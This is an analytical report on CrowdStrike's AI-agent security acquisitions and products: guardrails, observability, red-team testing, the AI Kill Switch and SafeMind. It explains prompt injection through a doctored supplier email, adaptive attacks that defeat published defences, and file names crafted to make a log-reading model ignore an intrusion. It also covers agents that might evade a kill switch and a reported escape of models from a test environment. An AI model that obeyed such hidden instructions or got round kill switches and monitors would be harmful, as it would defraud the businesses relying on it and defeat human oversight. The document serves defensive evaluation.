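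A guardrail that judges free text needs two accuracy figures: the share of attacks it catches and the share of ordinary messages it flags by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter catches 99% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the building firm receives 1,000 emails and two are malicious, the filter will probably flag both, along with about ten genuine ones. About five in six alerts would be false, even though the filter could fairly be called "99% accurate". The firm might then loosen the filter or start ignoring its alerts. The 99% catch rate would also apply only to attacks like those in the vendor's test, and attackers can adapt to a filter.

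### Fiddler as a filter and a recorder

Fiddler has guardrails too. Its Centor models filter malicious prompts and block harmful output while an agent runs. Deutscher reports Fiddler's claim that they add less than 80 milliseconds to each request they review. That delay is hardly noticeable in a chat, and it would add less than eight seconds to an agent's task with 100 requests, which wouldn't matter for paying invoices. It could matter more if a customer ran Centor and Guardian's filters one after the other. CrowdStrike will own both once the Fiddler deal closes, and it may well merge them.

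The main reason for the Fiddler purchase seems to be observability, which means recording an agent's steps so that people can see what it did and why. Otto reports that the product will trace decisions across several agents, flag made-up answers and changes in behavior, and create records for auditors. It works with common tools for building agents, including LangGraph, Amazon Bedrock and Google ADK. Kurtz calls it a "flight recorder", which is a good comparison because the record is most useful after something has gone wrong.

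Monitoring can also reveal gradual changes that no single step would show. Suppose the building firm switches to a newer model and its agent starts skipping the order lookup on one invoice in five. The payments might all still be correct for weeks. A chart showing that lookups had fallen from 100% of invoices to 80% would give the firm a reason to investigate before an invoice arrived for timber nobody had ordered.

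In its acquisition release, CrowdStrike (2026) promises that customers will be able to see what every agent did, understand why, and prove that it stayed within its task. If the record is complete, it can show what an agent did. Explaining why is harder, because much of the evidence is the reasoning that the model wrote along the way, and a model can leave out whatever actually influenced it. Proving that an agent stayed within its task requires both a complete record and a clear definition of the task. For example, "Pay suppliers' invoices" doesn't settle whether the agent may update a supplier's bank details.

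CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian already does some of the same work. According to SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents* (2026), it lists the agents on Windows and Mac computers and traces an action from the user's prompt, through the login and tools the agent used, to the result. CrowdStrike also stores this data in its log search system and offers a service in which its staff check agents' activity for signs of an attack.

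At the Barcelona conference, CrowdStrike announced another feature for that log system, Agent Insider Threat Detection. It learns what is normal for each agent and the person behind it, then raises an alert when the agent behaves differently. Alspach quotes CrowdStrike's chief product officer, AJ Shipley, as explaining that an agent can behave abnormally without breaking any rule, and that tools that look for violations will miss this. The feature could well catch an agent that suddenly reads every employee's salary, but it would be less likely to catch the doctored timber invoice, where only the account number is new.

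In an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), CrowdStrike says Guardian protects agents from attack and misuse, while Fiddler checks that they behaved as intended. These purposes overlap when an agent pays a thief, because it has been attacked and has also failed to behave as intended. An investigator would want the records from both products, preferably in one place.

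### Where Fiddler and Dreadnode overlap

Fiddler also evaluates agents before release, so CrowdStrike is buying two companies that test agents. Otto describes Fiddler as working after deployment and Dreadnode before it, but the same article mentions Fiddler's evaluations before production. According to CrowdStrike's announcement, those evaluations measure accuracy, task completion and compliance with policy.

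According to Deutscher, Fiddler examines how an agent processes a request to find the step that went wrong, while Dreadnode simulates an attacker. Fiddler can also try different models and settings to find the combination with the lowest risk. In the building firm's case, Fiddler might run the agent on 500 ordinary invoices and count the wrong amounts, missed orders and broken rules. Dreadnode would instead keep rewriting one invoice to try to get the agent to pay the wrong account.

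An evaluation on a representative set of invoices estimates how often the agent will fail in ordinary use. An attack search deliberately looks for unusual inputs, so its success rate is a poor estimate of how many of next month's invoices will go wrong. An agent could handle all 500 ordinary invoices correctly and still obey hidden instructions, or resist every attack and still regularly misread handwritten totals.

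Fiddler and Dreadnode overlap on security. Deutscher reports that Fiddler's pre-launch tests check for malicious code written by an AI and for leaks of training data. Dreadnode's catalogue includes attacks meant to extract data. A customer with both could use Fiddler to choose a model and settings, then use Dreadnode to attack the result. CrowdStrike hasn't announced plans to combine them this way.

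### What the AI Kill Switch can stop now

Shipley told SiliconANGLE in September 2026 that CrowdStrike had no kill switch for a rogue agent, at least not in the form customers might expect. On 3 November the company launched one. According to its release, an administrator can terminate an agent where it runs, block it from restarting and cut off its access to the corporate network, with every action recorded in an audit trail.

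The version on sale does less. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the switch blocks an agent's access to its models through an AI gateway, a server that passes requests between agents and models. CrowdStrike plans to add termination on the endpoint soon but has given no date. It is still developing controls for cloud systems, logins, online business software and browsers. In its own post, CrowdStrike (2026) also promises quick control over model access and calls this the foundation for coordinated containment. Several news reports, including Deutscher's, describe the full set of abilities as if customers already had them.

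The gateway was still in pre-beta, an early trial stage, when CrowdStrike launched Guardian on 1 September, according to EconoTimes' *Falcon Guardian Adds Runtime Controls to CrowdStrike’s AI Security Tools* (2026). Two months later it was generally available, at no extra charge to Guardian customers. The switch also works with other companies' gateways if the customer has connected them.

Cutting off the model should stop most agents quickly, because they can't make new tool calls without it. CrowdStrike told CNBC that the agents' code stays on the machine afterward (Subin, 2026, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*).

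This approach leaves some gaps. A payment that the agent has already submitted will still go through. A script that the agent wrote and started can keep running without the model. An agent that connects directly to a model, or uses one stored on the same computer, bypasses the gateway. Termination on the endpoint wouldn't recall a payment, but it would help with running scripts and probably with agents that bypass the gateway, at least on machines that have CrowdStrike's software.

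Kurtz wrote on X that the switch sits outside the model, where an agent can't argue with it, rewrite it or wait it out. Being outside the model is an important advantage over telling an agent to stop, since a model may ignore an instruction. It's less certain that an agent can't rewrite the switch, because an agent with administrator access to the right machine could change network settings or interfere with security software. According to Slashdot, Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says the switch's effectiveness depends partly on whether someone has compromised the agent or the security system itself, which environments the switch covers, and how soon somebody detects the problem.

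#### Waiting for a person to decide

Guardian can detect what an agent is doing, but a person has to decide whether to cut off the agent and, later, whether to restore its access. Shipley says that person can stop one agent or all AI in the company. The narrower option matters because stopping everything disrupts unrelated work. A firm that also uses agents for payroll and customer service will hesitate to halt them all over one odd payment, but might stop the invoice agent on fairly weak evidence.

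A human decision also takes time. CrowdStrike's Guardian product page warns that prompt injection and other threats can develop faster than security teams can detect and respond to them. If the invoice agent handles one invoice every 20 seconds, and someone needs 15 minutes to notice an alert, read the record and act, the agent will process another 45 invoices in the meantime. The bookkeeper's afternoon release of payments helps a great deal, because the firm can still take bad payments off the list before then. Without such a delay, people would often use the switch too late to stop those payments.

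Kaushik calls a kill switch an "emergency brake, not a rewind button". It won't undo changes to a system, retrieve leaked data or unsend a message. It can also leave a job half done. If someone stops the invoice agent after it has changed a supplier's account number but before it has prepared a payment, the wrong number stays in the register, and whoever restarts the agent needs to know that.

The launch came after members of the US Congress introduced the Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. They proposed it after OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. CrowdStrike's switch instead lets a customer cut off one of its own agents while the provider's model continues to run for everyone else.

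### From a finding to a repair

If Dreadnode's tests found a problem involving the supplier's email, the building firm would then have to fix it. CrowdStrike has described Guardian's recommendations only in general terms, so the repairs below are inferences from how the invoice agent works.

The firm could first **narrow the agent's permissions**. An agent that prepares payments doesn't need to edit bank details, so the firm could remove that ability and have an employee make such changes. CrowdStrike already sells a related control, Agentic IdP, which gives each agent its own identity, grants access only for the length of a task, and never gives an agent more access than the person who started it has. This would limit what a hijacked agent could do elsewhere in the firm, but it wouldn't stop the bad payment.

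**Human approval** would work best if it covered only payments to a new or changed account. With three such cases a week, a bookkeeper can phone each supplier on a number from the firm's own records rather than the one in the email. If all 200 payments needed approval, the bookkeeper would soon stop reading them.

A **new guardrail rule** could automatically compare each payment's account number with the register and hold any payment that doesn't match. The rule needs access to the register, which the firm's payment tool probably already has but a general AI filter may not. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would also help, but the firm shouldn't rely on it alone.

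The firm could also **change the model** or the instructions it receives. Fiddler's comparison of models and settings might help with the choice. A model that better resists hidden instructions would also protect against other attacks, including ones unrelated to payments. But changing the model or its instructions would affect everything else the agent does, so old test results would no longer apply. This is the only one of the four repairs meant to correct the agent's judgment, while the other three limit the damage when the agent is fooled.

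Whatever the firm chooses, it should **run the test again**. If the payment tool now compares account numbers, a few direct requests with wrong numbers will show whether the check works, because the check doesn't depend on chance. A new model needs many more runs. The original attack worked in 4 of 48 runs, or about 8%. If it failed in all 50 runs of a retest, that would be good evidence of an improvement, because an attack with an 8% success rate would fail 50 times in a row only about 1% of the time. But the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. The firm should also test ordinary invoices, because an agent that sets every invoice aside would pass the attack test. Fiddler's measure of task completion would suit the test of ordinary invoices.

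CrowdStrike has announced an automatic cycle of repair and retest for a different product, Agentic Adversary Emulation, which looks for ways an attacker could combine weaknesses to reach a company's most important systems. It then proposes patches, settings changes or new detection rules, and Red Tempest, CrowdStrike's attacking model, repeats the attack to see whether the fix worked. The product is in early access through some CrowdStrike partners. CrowdStrike could sensibly do the same with Dreadnode's tests, and might have Guardian write a guardrail rule directly from a finding, though both ideas are inferences.

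### What testing adds to the other layers

Guardrails and records only deal with what reaches the agent. If the building firm's guardrail blocks nothing for a month, the firm can't tell from the log whether there were no attacks or the guardrail missed them all. In a test, the firm knows which emails are malicious because the testers wrote them, so it can count the misses. It can also run the test before the agent has access to any real money.

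The firm can test the guardrail by running the same attacks with it off and on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers send 100 doctored emails and the agent falls for 20 of them with the guardrail off. When on, the guardrail blocks 90 of the 100, but only 12 of the 20 that would have worked. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 90% block rate, even though the guardrail stops only 60% of the attacks that would have worked on this firm's agent. The firm couldn't see this difference in Guardian's or Fiddler's logs without such a test.

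A test can also serve as a drill for the people involved. The testers start a harmless attack on a copy of the agent without telling the security team when, then measure how long the team takes to notice it, find the right agent and use the Kill Switch. They can also check whether the record contains every tool call, and whether anything continues to run after the gateway cuts off the model. A drill would give a measured time to replace the 15 minutes guessed in the earlier example.

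Dreadnode's tests can't directly help during an attack that nobody foresaw, because they don't monitor the live agent or block its requests. The firm then depends on controls that work without identifying the attack, such as the rule about account numbers or a daily limit on how much the agent can pay. If those fail, someone has to notice unusual behavior in the record and stop the agent.

Testing becomes useful again once investigators have found the malicious text. They can turn it into a new test, generate variations and run them against the firm's other agents, some of which may read mail from the same suppliers. If that takes a few hours, the firm may be able to protect those agents before the thief targets them, though it will have learned of the attack only because it reached the first agent.

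## What a test result shows and what it leaves open

An attack known to work 2% of the time has, as calculated earlier, about an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. Testers more often face the reverse problem. The test has found nothing, and they want to know how high the success rate could still be. Suppose 300 attempts all fail. The standard method is to find the rate *p* at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

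(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

With 95% confidence, the true rate is at most about 1%. A shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of attempts. For the building firm, 1% isn't very reassuring, because if 1% of doctored invoices succeed, a thief who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one payment. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

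The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones tried. If the testers sent the same email 300 times, the result covers only that email. Even 300 different emails would cover only the kind their software tends to write, and the thief may write another kind.

Real attempts aren't fully independent either. VentureBeat cites figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a technical report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a test on a graphical interface without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. If attempts were independent, 20 would have been enough to reach 98%. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost always failed in others. Treating attempts as independent can therefore overstate what an attacker gains by repeating a trick, and an attacker who keeps failing has good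 reason to try something different.

### Defences that pass fixed tests

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker revises the attack based on how the target responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

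Two of the defences change the instructions the model receives. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model specially trained to resist injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

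These conditions favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues allowed a lot of computing power, and when they attacked filters, they used the filter's confidence score as feedback. A thief who emails the building firm sees at most whether the money arrives. The 90% figure is therefore a poor forecast of what would happen to a particular company. But an attacker can sometimes practise on a private copy of a defence, as Pearce and Landers did with Proofpoint's email filter, and many AI defences are free to download.

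Later work with smaller budgets found the same pattern. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o mini, but 28% of adaptive attacks succeeded. The two PIGuard results aren't directly comparable because they come from different set-ups, but they suggest how much a defence's score depends on the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on a small open model succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that did well on fixed tests.

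Some defences held up in *AutoDojo*, especially system-level ones, which restrict what an agent can do rather than trying to recognise malicious text. The building firm's rule comparing account numbers is a simple example.

An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist injection, tested its own model with an automated attack tool. The tool got no signal about which attempts were closer to working, so it couldn't improve. The paper therefore doesn't count the failed attack as evidence that the model was robust. A customer whose test finds nothing should check whether the scores rose during the search, because if they didn't, the result is weak evidence of safety.

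### The Gray Swan competition

A large public competition in late 2025 tested AI agents against human attackers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, helped with the analysis.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios covering agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each, a participant acting as the attacker could change one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to do the harmful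 thing and, in nearly every scenario, also give a final reply that hid it from the user.

Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The rates per scenario look much worse. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate for every model, so participants would probably have found more in a longer competition.

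The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 of these that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasizes this one-way pattern. For Dreadnode's customers, attacks that work on an older model such as Llama Scout may therefore be poor evidence about an agent built on a stronger one.

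The competition gave attackers some unrealistic advantages. They could see the whole conversation before writing the attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked developers to turn off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound, but only for attacks that get a single chance. They didn't study attackers who build up to a request over several exchanges. They also scored each attempt only once, and many successful attacks failed when rerun on the same model.

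### Newer models and stronger attackers

Developers have made progress since then. The Decoder reports that on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 worked in any of 129 scenarios. By the shortcut above, the true rate for similar scenarios could still be about 2%.

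Old attacks are now close to useless for comparing the best models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, replayed human attacks from the competition on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and none worked. They then had GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack defending models that were learning at the same time, write new attacks for the same kind of scenario, and just under 4% succeeded. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so an attacker with a different style might do better.

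Google DeepMind's results from November 2026 show how much the choice of attacker matters. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 copies of an attacking model share notes while searching for injections that worked. The test had 100 scenarios, and a target passed a scenario only if every attempt failed. The table shows the results for Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust target they tested.

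| Attacking model | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios Gemini 4 Argon passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 150 | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 150 | 96.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66% |

A tester who used only DeepSeek's model would have found no weakness. A third of the scenarios failed with the strongest attacker and slightly more than twice as many attempts. Dreadnode's Llama Scout study used Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same series as Kimi K3, to write its attacks. A customer should therefore ask which model ran the attacks and for how long before relying on a clean result.

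Google designed its test to make the attacks hard to stop. The attacker's goal was usually harmless, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor, so a model couldn't block the attack by detecting harm. Google also turned off the defences it normally runs outside the model. A request to pay a thief would probably fail more often.

### Judges that miscount

All these rates depend on a person or program deciding which attempts succeeded. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested jailbreaks on three Claude models. During each attack, one model flagged apparent successes, which a panel of five models from different companies then reviewed. A success counted only if at least four of the five classified the reply as harmful.

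The panel upheld between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged successes, depending on the target and the kind of attack. At the low end, a report based on the first judge alone would have overstated the success rate more than sixfold. The panel's strictest member called 20% of the flagged replies harmful and its most lenient called 66.5% harmful, so changing the judge could triple the measured rate without any change to the target.

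Judges also miss successes, and the panel couldn't correct this because it reviewed only what the first judge had flagged. Franco read a small sample of confirmed jailbreaks and found that about a fifth began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening would miss these. Misses also weaken a clean result. If a judge detects only 80% of successes, 300 attempts with no reported success are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, rather than 1%.

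Nasr and colleagues also found automated judges unreliable and checked all their successful attacks by hand. Testers can avoid much of this problem with agents by checking what the agents do. Software verified the harmful action in 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios, much as Dreadnode's software checks tool calls. Even so, when Wallace and colleagues replayed the competition's attacks on GPT-5.6, they found that the only recorded success had been misgraded and the correct total was zero.

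### Different surroundings and later changes

A model's resistance to injection attacks can depend on the setting. According to VentureBeat, 17.8% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on the graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. A supplier who tells the building firm that its model passed an injection test may be describing an agent with very different tools from the one the firm would use.

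An artificial setting can bias a test result in either direction. In the competition, attacks on tool-using agents succeeded 4.8% of the time and attacks on coding agents 2.5%. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding agents did better partly because their scenarios came from real work sessions, which may have looked more like the models' safety training. If so, crude simulations make agents seem more vulnerable than they are. But a simulation can also predict a real failure. GPT-Red practised on a simulated version of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

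Models can also rank differently depending on whether a test uses one message or several, as Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems*. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, but the finding is plausible. A firm that chose its model from a single-message ranking could choose the wrong one for an agent that exchanges emails with suppliers.

Test results also go out of date when the model changes, and a newer model isn't always more robust. In the two kinds of attack that Franco ran against all three Claude models, 2.7% of attempts succeeded on Fable 5 and 8.2% on its successor, Fable 5.1. The newer model did worse in nine of ten categories of harm. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. Anthropic reported mixed results for another model in the series, Mythos 5.1, which responded badly to single harmful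 requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

These results show that the building firm can't assume its agent would pay fewer thieves after an upgrade, though they don't show that it would pay more, because they are jailbreak results. The same applies when the firm adds a tool or a supplier edits an MCP server's description, because the test covered the earlier combination.

### What security teams report about missed flaws

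*Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of 455 security professionals at organizations with more than 500 employees. Of the teams surveyed, 78% reported that an automated scanner had missed serious flaws. Support for fully automated penetration testing, in which software alone tries to break in, fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026. A mix of automation and human testers was preferred by 47%.

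Cobalt, which commissioned the survey, sells human-led testing, so these results suit its business. A small number of the respondents were also its customers. The 78% figure counts teams that had at least one such miss, which a large organization could easily have, and there is no matching figure for flaws that human testers missed. "Automated scanning tools" is also a broad category that includes many scanners that only look for known patterns, while Dreadnode's software revises its attacks.

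The survey is better evidence of what buyers want than of how well the tools work. Buyers still want some automation, and 47% favored automated testing for low-risk systems, up 22 percentage points in a year. Finding a flaw also doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. In Cobalt's earlier data on its own tests, customers had fixed just 38% of the flaws found in language model applications, and the average time to resolve one had risen from 19 days to 36.

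The results of direct comparisons between people and machines have changed quickly. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while human participants succeeded in all of them. The study compared one search method with the combined efforts of a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical human tester would have done better than the search. By July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red succeeded more often than human attackers in the competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. They add that people may still think of situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Somebody also has to choose the scenarios, and neither human nor automated testing will reveal a flaw that those scenarios leave out.

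### How good are the replies?

Defenders of automated testing can answer some of these objections by arguing that even a fixed test is useful if the company repeats it, because it catches regressions (faults that return or get worse after a change). The evidence for this is fairly good. Franco detected the apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 by running the same harmful requests against both. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind goes further by continuously running adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, and credits these tests with making the models more resistant. Google also catalogues newly discovered attacks and employs human red teams to protect its Workspace office software.

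In a regression test, the attacker and the judge have to stay the same, or the customer can't tell what caused a change in the score. But a test that never changes gradually stops being informative, as the competition's attacks did for GPT-5.6. A sensible customer would keep one fixed set for comparison and run a fresh search alongside it.

Another reply is that most attackers use known tricks, so blocking those prevents most of the harm. This is plausible, because criminals have little reason to invent new methods while old ones work. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found that long-known forms of persuasion were still among the most successful in the competition. But the participants were competing for prizes, so their choices are weak evidence of what criminals do. None of these studies counted attacks on real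 companies. The older tricks are also becoming less effective against the best models. Against Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, fixed disguises such as encoding a request succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts, while adaptive search succeeded in 5% to 9% across the three models in Franco's study.

An attack agent can search beyond a fixed catalogue, which is the reply most relevant to Dreadnode. Kurakin and colleagues tested this fairly directly, with Gemini 4 Argon attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash. The target passed 35% of the scenarios when the attacker had no list of strategies, and 34% when the attacker had a list prepared in advance. When the attacker started with an empty list and could add each new strategy that worked, the target passed only 5%.

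A prepared list helped a weaker attacker, reducing the share of scenarios passed from 91% to 73%. The strongest attacker instead needed a way to learn from one scenario to the next. Dreadnode's catalogue of more than 100 attacks may therefore become less valuable as attacking models improve. Google and OpenAI have shown that their own attackers can find new attacks, but Dreadnode hasn't published a comparable test of its agent.

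## Why CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode

CrowdStrike says it agreed to buy Dreadnode, for a reported $95 million, because it wants a product that tests customers' AI systems before release and because it wants to improve its own security models. It probably also wanted to hire a team with rare skills and keep up with its rivals, but these motives are inferences. Dreadnode's long catalogue of attacks may be a weaker reason for the purchase, since Google's results suggest that strong attacking models need a prepared catalogue less and less.

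### The missing product

CrowdStrike's guardrails, records and Kill Switch deal with agents already running. Alspach reports that Dreadnode is meant to help CrowdStrike's customers and sales partners find weaknesses before they deploy AI more widely.

CrowdStrike's consultants have offered AI red teaming since 2024, and Fiddler also evaluates agents before release, but CrowdStrike lacked attack software that customers could run themselves. Such software matters because a firm might hire consultants once a year but change its agent's model or tools every month.

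Testing could also help CrowdStrike sell more protection. Otto quotes Kurtz's argument that companies will use more agents if they are certain they can stop any of them. Kurtz was talking about the Kill Switch, but the same reasoning applies to testing. A building firm that doesn't trust its invoice agent will keep it in a trial, where CrowdStrike has little to gain from protecting it.

CrowdStrike could have built a testing product itself, since many of the attacks are free and the plain-English interface is fairly easy to copy. Buying Dreadnode saves time, but it also brings in Dreadnode's staff. They will join the Cyber Superintelligence Lab, CrowdStrike's AI research group, which suggests that CrowdStrike wanted them for more than maintaining the software.

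### How SafeMind works

CrowdStrike announced the lab on 1 September 2026 at its Las Vegas conference. According to CrowdStrike (2026), the lab brings together AI researchers, people who attack networks with permission, and people who respond to break-ins. Bartley Richardson, the company's chief AI and autonomous systems officer, leads it.

The lab's first product, SafeMind, came out the same day. It consists of two models, Red Tempest for attack and Blue Solano for defense, and the harnesses that connect them to tools. CrowdStrike (2026) says it trained the models on records from its sensors, its research on attackers, its analysts' notes and 15 years of work on real break-ins. The models are based on Nemotron, a family of open models from NVIDIA.

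The two models work in a loop, usually on a copy of a company's network. NVIDIA describes the stages in a technical post about a joint test. At the building firm, one round might go like this:

1. Red Tempest receives a goal, such as reaching the payroll records. It starts with a junior employee's login, finds a password in a shared file and uses it to enter the payroll server. CrowdStrike's sensors record the activity.
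2. Blue Solano compares the attacker's steps with the sensor records to see which ones raised an alert. Suppose none did.
3. Blue Solano writes a detection rule, which raises an alert when activity matches a pattern. This one might look for an account that opens many shared files and then logs in to an unfamiliar server. Software replays the recorded attack to see whether the rule catches it, and rejects rules that only recognise a particular machine or user.
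4. Red Tempest attacks again, now with information about the new defence. It might search the files more slowly or look for another route. The loop continues until it can't find a way through.

A detection rule leaves the attack path open, although CrowdStrike describes the defending model as closing it. The password is still in the shared file, and someone has to notice the alert and act on it. To close the path, the firm would have to delete the file and change the password. NVIDIA's test measured only detection rules, so it provides little evidence of how well SafeMind makes such repairs.

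Red Tempest can attack only what the firm includes in the copy. If the firm has forgotten about an old server and leaves it out, the loop may end with a route through that server still open on the real network.

### CrowdStrike's claims for SafeMind

CrowdStrike claims that SafeMind has a 29% higher detection rate than leading general models and open-source alternatives, completes repairs six times faster, and cuts the cost of detection and repair by 99%. *CrowdStrike builds security frontier models with Nvidia and opens an AI lab* (Riley, 2026) points out that the company did not disclose which models it compared or its method. Techzine's *CrowdStrike pits offensive and defensive AI against each other* concludes that the results are hard to assess independently.

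The 29% improvement is hard to interpret without the other models' detection rate. If they caught 50% of attacks, a rate 29% higher would be 64.5%, but if they caught 10%, it would be only 12.9%, which is too low to rely on. CrowdStrike also gave no false alarm rate, and a system can catch more attacks by flagging more ordinary activity. The sixfold speed-up is also hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a completed repair or whether the time includes a person's approval.

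According to NVIDIA's technical post, CrowdStrike found in internal testing that Blue Solano was 13% more accurate than the best competing model at 97% lower cost, but another NVIDIA post (2026) puts the saving at 99%.

NVIDIA published much more about the joint test, which used an isolated copy of its computing infrastructure. An NVIDIA model running with ordinary software wrote detection rules, and 16.5% of them caught the recorded attack. Switching to a model specially trained to write rules, and adding better tools and automatic checks, raised the share to 41.9%.

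The researchers then tried the rules that had passed on eight new attacks of the same general kind. They compared the specialised system with one built on an unnamed leading model:

| | Specialised system | System with a leading general model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that caught the recorded attack | 11 | 35 |
| Of those, rules that caught at least one new attack | 5 (45%) | 10 (29%) |
| New attacks caught by rules that raised no false alarms | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
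| Rules that also passed a final quality review | 3 | 0 |

The specialised system wrote fewer rules, but 45% of them worked on new attacks, compared with 29% of the general model's. That 29% is unrelated to the 29% in CrowdStrike's announcement. With so few rules, the gap could easily be due to chance. The quality review is better evidence for the specialised system, since three of its rules passed and together caught all eight attacks.

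NVIDIA acknowledges that the test covered one family of attacks, included too little ordinary traffic to predict false alarms in real use, and is not a general benchmark. In *CrowdStrike and NVIDIA Launch Dual-Use Cybersecurity AI*, Mboizi (2026) likewise argues that SafeMind's value will depend on its false alarms, its safeguards and its performance outside CrowdStrike's own tests.

### What Dreadnode could add to SafeMind

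In the Barcelona keynote, Kurtz said of Dreadnode's software that "what it learns will make SafeMind's model even stronger", but he didn't say how.

The simplest explanation is that CrowdStrike wants Dreadnode's researchers to help train Red Tempest. CrowdStrike's headline figures all measure detection and repair, not how well Red Tempest attacks. Dreadnode's staff have built attacking agents, practice networks and automated judges, and their Ares system already pits attackers against defenders in much the same way as SafeMind. CrowdStrike's own data comes mostly from watching criminals on customers' networks. That data is excellent for training a defender, but training an attacking model also requires a practice environment and a reliable way to tell whether an attack succeeded.

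Records of attacks on AI systems, which Kurtz's remark seems to mean, might help less. Red Tempest would learn little about moving between servers from a transcript of someone persuading a chatbot to reveal a secret. Such transcripts become useful once networks contain agents that an attacker can exploit. At the building firm, Red Tempest could then learn to send the invoice agent a doctored email instead of looking for an administrator's password.

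Dreadnode could also test SafeMind. Blue Solano reads records of an attacker's activity, and attackers choose some of the text in those records, such as file names and commands. An intruder could name a file "routine backup, already approved, ignore" to try to get the model to overlook it. Dreadnode tests for weaknesses to this kind of attack, which is called prompt injection. CrowdStrike hasn't announced such tests of SafeMind, but it has good reason to run them.

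"What it learns," in Kurtz's remark, could include the weaknesses that tests find in customers' agents. A transcript of a successful attack on the invoice agent might contain suppliers' names, internal instructions and a working method of theft. CrowdStrike already trains on customers' sensor data, so customers should find out before the first test whether it will also train on their test results, and what it removes from them.

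### Overlap with Agentic Adversary Emulation

On 4 November, the day after the Dreadnode announcement, CrowdStrike launched Agentic Adversary Emulation. According to CrowdStrike (2026), the product runs on SafeMind. Its cycle of attack, repair and retest is close to what a Dreadnode customer would want.

The two products mostly attack different things. Adversary Emulation looks for routes through a network, while Dreadnode's main product looks for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. The first is what Pearce and Landers call hacking with AI, and the second is what they call hacking on AI. Shipley told reporters that the attack techniques aren't new, only faster and more widespread, and called the weaknesses preventable. A language model's susceptibility to the hidden text in the timber supplier's email is a different kind of weakness, because the firm can't install a patch that makes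 the model ignore the text.

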